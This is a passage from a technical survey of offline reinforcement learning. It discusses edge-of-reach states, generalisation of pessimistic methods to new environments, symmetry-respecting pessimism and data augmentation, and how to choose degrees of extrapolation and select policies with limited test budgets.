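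SCAS uses its dynamics model to train the policy but computes the training targets from recorded next states. Model-based methods also let the agent practise inside the model. The agent starts from a recorded state, acts for a few steps, and adds the predicted transitions to its training data. This lets it try unseen actions, but some of the next states in the targets now come from the model instead of the dataset, which removes the protection against unseen states during training.

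Practice runs are short because prediction errors accumulate. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this has a harmful side effect. Suppose the recorded positions on a line run from −2 to 2, the agent moves by at most 0.1 per step, and each practice run starts at a recorded position and lasts ten steps. The agent can reach 2.95 only on the tenth step, when the run ends, so 2.95 appears in the training data as a next state but never as a state from which the agent acts. Its estimated value is used in the training targets, but no update ever corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

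They tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. If prediction errors were the main problem, scores should have risen. The table shows the results for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertain predictions, and for their own method, RAVL:

| Data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
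|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

With the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so MOBILE's penalty is zero. The collapse on Hopper and Walker2d suggests that the penalty had mainly been suppressing edge-of-reach states. These states tend to lie far from the data, where the model is also least certain. In a simple two-dimensional task, Sims and colleagues fixed the same failure by supplying correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states used in training.

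Like EDAC, RAVL takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble of Q-networks, but it doesn't penalise every departure from the recorded actions. Its networks also train on the policy's own actions in the model, so their estimates differ mainly at states from which the agent never acted. The policy can move far from the recorded actions as long as it avoids those states. This helped on HalfCheetah's medium data, where RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9, but not on Hopper's, where RAVL scored 90.6 and EDAC 101.6.

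This freedom depends on an accurate model. Sims and colleagues point out that models of the usual benchmark tasks are very accurate, and that on other tasks a designer may also need to guard against prediction errors.

### New levels, goals and teams

A new task can make every state unfamiliar. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained algorithms on some environments and tested them on others, using new levels of two-dimensional video games and new instructions for a shopping website. An earlier version of the work, *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same benchmark. Offline methods did worse in new environments than online methods did. Popular offline reinforcement learning algorithms also did no better there than plain imitation of the recorded behaviour, which they are meant to improve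 on.

The more recent *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for teams of agents. Offline reinforcement learning generalised better than imitation, especially with mixed-quality data. The researchers trained networks on four kinds of cooperative task, including a simulated warehouse, and tested them on layouts and team sizes that were not in the data. Their datasets come from successive stages of an online training run, so they include many poor decisions that an imitator would copy. This may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier result, but the tasks and networks also differ.

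Hidaoui and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the number of training tasks separately. Adding transitions from the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks, while performance on new ones levelled off. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied average returns on new tasks by 5.4 in the warehouse and 1.3 in a foraging game. But in the foraging game, the version of CQL they tested got worse as they added tasks, possibly because most of that data came from near-expert play.

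Caution about unseen actions still matters when the surroundings stay the same and only the goal changes. Jeen studied forward-backward representations, a method that learns from data without a fixed reward and produces a policy once someone specifies a goal. In one maze, he removed every leftward movement from the data and tested policies for reaching two different targets. The ordinary method overestimated the value of the missing movements and reached neither target. A pessimistic version, which lowers the values of unseen actions for all goals, reached both. The pessimistic version's advantage grew as the dataset shrank.

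### Pessimism that respects a symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount in new environments. Their test case is a robot arm with two joints. The shoulder sits on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Training uses four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and testing uses 100 others. The best torques and the correct value of each torque stay the same when the whole arm is rotated. A network that learned this symmetry from the four training positions would solve all the others.

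To isolate the effect of pessimism, Weltevrede and colleagues trained the network to reproduce fixed target values, without bootstrapping. They measured pessimism by $\eta$, the largest amount by which a target lies below the true value.

Their first theorem covers targets that are the same in all rotated training positions. If the best action's target exceeds the others by a large enough margin, an infinitely wide network chooses optimally in the test positions with high probability, however large $\eta$ is. The proof bounds how far the network's outputs at a new angle can differ from the targets at the matching training state. For example, if no output is off by more than 0.2, an action whose target is 0.5 above the others still has the highest output.

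The proof has a gap in how it limits the network's error. That limit grows with the size of the targets, but Weltevrede and colleagues use the size of the true values instead because pessimistic values are lower. A lower value can be larger in absolute terms. For example, lowering a true value of 1 by 10 gives −9, which is nine times as large. The required margin may therefore grow with $\eta$. If pessimism lowers only the inferior actions, the actual margin grows too, and the conclusion may still hold. If it lowers all actions equally, the actual margin stays the same and the proof gives no guarantee for large $\eta$.

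The second theorem states that mild pessimism with the wrong pattern can generalise worse than extreme pessimism with the right one. It rests on a task where the agent stands on a circle and has three actions. One ends the episode with a reward, and the other two do nothing. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\eta = 1$, the targets are as follows, together with what the same pattern implies at an angle that training leaves out:

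| Position | Take the reward | Idle action 1 | Idle action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 45° (not in training) | 1 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

In all four training positions, no target exceeds the true value, and the action that earns the reward has the highest target. But the values of the idle actions follow a rotation, and a network that continues this rotation to the unseen state at 45° values one of them at 1.16. This overestimate, which results from pessimism at the recorded states, would make the agent idle forever and earn nothing. The proof uses the same step about the size of the targets, so it does not fully establish how large $\eta$ must be for a real network to fail.

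Experiments with the robot arm support both claims for ordinary networks. The table gives average returns over 50 training runs, where 1 is the best possible result:

| | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, test positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
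| Asymmetric, test positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism of 10 did far better in new positions than asymmetric pessimism of 0.1. The drop to 0.23 overstates the effect on generalisation, because at that setting the network also failed in half of the training positions. At $\eta = 1$, both networks succeeded in every training position, so their test returns of 0.99 and 0.68 are a cleaner comparison.

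The symmetric returns rise with $\eta$ partly because of how Weltevrede and colleagues built the targets. They lowered only the values of inferior actions, so more pessimism widened the gap between the best action and the rest. In offline learning, the inferior actions aren't known in advance. The algorithm instead lowers the values of actions missing from the data, which may include the best one.

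### Rotated copies of the data

An offline dataset is rarely symmetric. If it contains a certain torque at one shoulder position but not at another, CQL lowers that torque's value only where it is missing. Data augmentation can counter this by adding transformed copies of the data, here with the arm rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

Most earlier work simply trains on the larger dataset. Weltevrede and colleagues compared this with a consistency loss, which keeps the original data for ordinary training and separately penalises any difference between the network's outputs for a state and for its rotated copy. They recorded ten trajectories at a single shoulder position. The expert data came from a good policy, the suboptimal data from the same policy with 60% random actions, and the mixed data from both. Average test returns over 20 runs were:

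| Algorithm and data | No augmentation | Training on rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both forms of augmentation helped a great deal. On suboptimal data, the consistency loss raised IQL's test return from 0.32 to 0.85, while its return at the training position rose only from 0.75 to 0.80. Expert data was the only case in which the consistency loss was clearly better for CQL than training on rotated copies.

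In IQL, the gain came entirely from applying the consistency loss to the policy. When Weltevrede and colleagues applied it to the value networks alone, the test return on suboptimal data stayed at 0.32, because IQL still derived its policy from the original states. The IQL results therefore support teaching a policy a known symmetry, but they provide little evidence about pessimistic values. CQL is a closer test of those values because the augmentation acts on them directly, and there the consistency loss had a smaller advantage.

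### Should pessimism be as mild as possible?

Weltevrede and colleagues use their results to argue against the view that pessimism should be only as strong as necessary, which they associate with Lyu and colleagues' work on MCQ. But the MCQ work concerns unseen actions within a single task. Weltevrede and colleagues' theorems also assume that the pessimistic policy is already optimal in the training environments, so they exclude the performance loss that mild extrapolation is supposed to avoid.

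Suppose the earlier reward $1-(a-0.6)^2$ holds at every shoulder position, and the recorded torques are 0.3 and 0.5. A learner that strongly lowers the value of every unseen torque, equally at all positions, will choose 0.5 everywhere. Although its pessimism is symmetric, the learner repeats the same small mistake at every new position. Milder pessimism could let it find the best torque, 0.6.

Mild extrapolation alone is not enough when the environment changes. Suppose the data contain a torque of 0.5 at one shoulder position and 0.1 at another. A distance limit of 0.1 lets the learner reach the best torque at the first position but no more than 0.2 at the second. Uneven data will affect any rule that measures distance from recorded actions in this way. Loosening the limit for both positions would also admit less reliable values. Sharing the data between the two positions would solve the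 problem without extending the limit.

So far, the evidence for that remedy comes from one simulated arm, and the remedy requires the designer to know a symmetry in advance. It is obvious that rotating the arm leaves the best torques unchanged, but no comparable transformation turns one hospital patient's chart into a valid chart for another.

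## How can one choose how far to extrapolate?

The right degree of extrapolation depends heavily on the data. For DMG on locomotion tasks, Mao and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1 on weaker data and 10 on medium-expert and expert data, but they give no procedure for choosing the weight on a new dataset. In D4RL, each dataset's name indicates its quality. A hospital's charts have no such label, and although the recorded outcomes show how well past doctors did, they don't show how much better those doctors could have done.

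Training several policies with different settings and keeping the best requires trying them out, which offline learning is meant to avoid. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, criticise earlier work for tuning settings this way, often with many undocumented tests in the simulator. They propose that a method should consist of an algorithm and a fixed range of values for each setting, the same for every dataset. For DMG on locomotion, that range would contain both 0.1 and 10, and the tests needed to choose between them would count as part of the method.

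### Signals from the recorded data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return without running the policy. A common version, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a new Q-function for each finished policy $\pi$ with the target $r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$. This target contains no maximum, but $\pi(s')$ can still be an unseen action. In the one-state loop with $c = 1.01$, an evaluation using the same features would give 10,100 for a policy that always takes the unseen action and 100 for one that repeats the recorded action, although both earn 100. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would also bring back maximisation bias.

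Another signal, the learned value, takes less work to obtain because training has already produced it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, selects settings by the average learned value at the end of training. This rule is risky for choosing how far to extrapolate. In DMG's tests, learned values rose when Mao and colleagues loosened either control, so the rule would tend to select the setting that extrapolates most.

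Learned values are more useful for detecting overestimation. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so any higher learned value must be wrong. Mao and colleagues subtract 1 from every AntMaze reward, which makes 0 the highest possible return and any positive learned value an error. However, this check misses overestimates that stay below the limit, such as a learned value of −40 for a policy worth −80.

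Steady growth in the values is a weaker warning, because correct values also grow as information about rewards spreads backwards, as in the one-state loop with $c = 1$. The average Bellman error on held-out transitions can be low even when the values are wrong. In the same loop with $c = 1.01$, the error falls to zero when the value is a hundred times too high.

Disagreement among an ensemble of Q-networks indicates where the data leave values uncertain, but networks that extrapolate in the same direction can give similar estimates that are all wrong. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty and calls for more reliable measures. Even an exact measure of uncertainty wouldn't identify the best policy, because the value of a poor policy that imitates the data can be very certain.

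Distance to the recorded actions also favours imitation, because it ranks a recorded torque above a better one nearby. Average squared distance can even favour an action unlike any in the data, such as the steering command that hits the post.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, compared fitted Q-evaluation, Bellman error, distance and random choice on simulated industrial control, energy management and stock trading. None was consistently best. Distance often did reasonably well on the industrial and energy tasks, perhaps because it adds some caution after training. Random choice was competitive when few tests were allowed and was sometimes the best. They also cite a 2020 study by Paine and colleagues in which value estimates worked best on simulated robots.

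Choosing a policy from recorded data alone has worked no better in more recent results. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained sixteen policies on each of sixteen locomotion datasets, using four algorithms, each with four combinations of batch size and learning rate. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy obtainable by fine-tuning any of the candidates scores 100. The policy with the highest off-policy estimate averaged 31.0, while the best of the sixteen averaged 79.0. They do not report the average for a randomly chosen candidate, so it is unclear how much the estimates helped. The algorithms differ in how they handle unseen actions, but the experiment did not vary the degree of extrapolation within any one algorithm.

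### How many policies may one test?

If a few tests are possible, the best choice of algorithm depends on how many. Suppose three settings of an algorithm would return 10, 20 and 60. Trying one at random gives 30 on average, trying two and keeping the better gives 46.7, and trying all three gives 60. An algorithm whose results vary widely between settings therefore needs more tests to reach its best performance.

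Kurenkov and Kolesnikov calculated this expected best return from published results on Hopper. The table below includes PLAS, an algorithm that keeps the policy's actions close to those in the dataset.

| Algorithm | Settings tried in all | One policy tested | Three tested | Eight tested | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
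| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 |

Imitation comes first with up to four tests. A paper that reported only the last column would miss this, because that column compares the best of thirty settings for conservative Q-learning with the best of three for imitation, and conservative Q-learning is far ahead. Imitation was also competitive in many of the other tasks when few tests were possible, so someone who can test only one or two policies may do best not to extrapolate at all.

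These figures count policies and assume that testing a policy reveals its true average return. They also reflect only the best result and leave out the harm that the other policies might do during testing. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits the method's use where failures are dangerous.

Jackson and colleagues count test episodes instead, because a policy's score in a single episode can be far from its average. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while seven others score 100 a third of the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 60. After one episode each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the seven looks better than the steady policy. If only one of the seven were tested, the chance would be 33%. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor policies" among those that ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, produced on Hopper's medium data. The first few extra tests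 made the choice worse, before repeated tests of the same policies could correct it.

They compared ten algorithms on nine datasets by repeatedly drawing eight trained policies and simulating a limited number of test episodes. No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC was best for at least one number of test episodes on five datasets, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) on four. They then replaced ReBRAC's plain imitation term with IQL's weighted one, which gives an actor much like DMG's. The new algorithm beat ReBRAC at every number of test episodes on six datasets and IQL on seven, even though its settings covered a wider range than ReBRAC's. Combining weighted imitation with a Q-function can therefore work well when only a limited number of test episodes is available for tuning. The experiment did not include DMG's blended target.

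### Relaxing the limits after training

If the policy can keep learning while in use, the initial degree of extrapolation can be changed later. When Mao and colleagues continued the AntMaze training in the simulator, they gradually raised $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowered the penalty weight $\nu$ from 0.5 to 0.005. They multiplied $\nu$ by 0.99 every 1,000 steps, which brings it to its lower limit after about 460,000 of the million steps. Both changes bring DMG closer to ordinary online learning, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $\nu = 0$.

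The extra training raised DMG's total by 117 points, to 556.4 out of a possible 600, and IQL's by 98, to 490.4. TD3 trained from scratch in the simulator scored 0 on all six datasets. Almost all of the difference between the two gains comes from one dataset:

| AntMaze data | Change with IQL | Change with DMG |
|---|---|---|
| umaze, diverse | −3.4 | +13.8 |
| the other five together | +101.4 | +103.2 |

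DMG already had most of its final 66-point lead before the extra training. Mao and colleagues did not compare the schedule with fixed settings, so the results don't show how much of the lead came from loosening the controls.

Bozkurt and colleagues treat the choice of policy and further training as one problem. Their procedure starts with the policy that off-policy evaluation ranks first. Each round spends 10,000 simulator steps on training it further and another 10,000 on testing it. A simple statistical model then forecasts the policy's future scores from its recent ones, and the procedure switches to another candidate if that candidate's optimistic forecast is higher. The table shows scores for a total budget of 160,000 steps, on average and for two contrasting datasets:

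| Procedure | All sixteen datasets | Hopper, random | Walker2d, medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the policy with the highest off-policy estimate | 31.0 | 0.6 | 22.7 |
| spend the whole budget training that policy further | 36.7 | 57.6 | 6.1 |
| test all sixteen equally and keep the best | 78.5 | 3.8 | 100.0 |
| switch between candidates while training them | 85.0 | 62.1 | 97.5 |

On Hopper's random data, every initial policy was poor and further training was essential. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, one candidate was already as good as any policy further training could produce, and training the wrong candidate made it worse. Testing all sixteen policies equally gives each only 10,000 steps, or ten full-length episodes, but choosing a policy this way came within half a point of always choosing the best initial policy. Such testing is easy in a simulator, but in a hospital it would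 mean treating patients with sixteen untested policies.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that actively choosing which policies to train further uses a limited budget better than committing to one policy or dividing the budget equally. The same procedure could be used to choose between DMG policies with different penalties, but neither study tested this.

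### Does caution assume that learning has ended?

In September 2026, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors* argued that much of the field's caution comes from treating the offline policy as final. Avoiding uncertain actions is sensible for a policy that can't correct itself, but one that will go on learning may miss good actions that a few trials would have revealed. The paper therefore proposes training an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that bases each decision on the history so far. It can try some uncertain actions and switch to others when they fail, without updating its network weights.

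For example, suppose a recorded action always earns 0.6 and an unseen one always earns either 1 or 0, with equal probability. A fixed policy should choose the recorded action, which earns 6 over ten steps, compared with an expected 5 for the unseen one. An adaptive policy can try the unseen action once and return to the recorded one if it earns nothing. Its expected total is

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times (0 + 9 \times 0.6) = 7.7$$

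The trial is worthwhile only if there is time to use the result and a bad outcome would be tolerable. With a single step, the recorded action is better. If the bad outcome gave a reward of −20 instead of 0, the expected total over ten steps would be −2.3.

The paper favours a Bayesian version of this idea. The learner keeps a range of possible environments that fit the data, weighted by their probability, and updates the weights as the policy acts. Mild extrapolation instead relies on a single learned value for each nearby action. DMG's policy is also deterministic, so it does not keep alternative actions available. During the extra AntMaze training, it explored only through random noise added to its actions.

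As evidence, the paper cites earlier studies of simple decision problems in which adaptive policies beat fixed ones, and research on language models suggesting that reinforcement learning often strengthens behaviour a model already has without reliably finding new behaviour. It includes no new experiments for its main argument. The AntMaze results offer little support, because IQL, which learns its values and policy only from recorded actions, gained almost as much from further training as DMG on five of the six datasets. A direct test would compare offline policies by their total return over several episodes as they learn, which the paper notes existing benchmarks rarely measure.

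The paper also concedes that caution serves to prevent overestimated values during training. These values can diverge before anyone uses the policy, so the chance to correct it later does not prevent the problem. Relaxing the limits brings the problem back, and the paper suggests that planning over longer sequences in a learned model could help. It accepts that some caution may remain necessary, and that designers could adjust it while the policy is in use.
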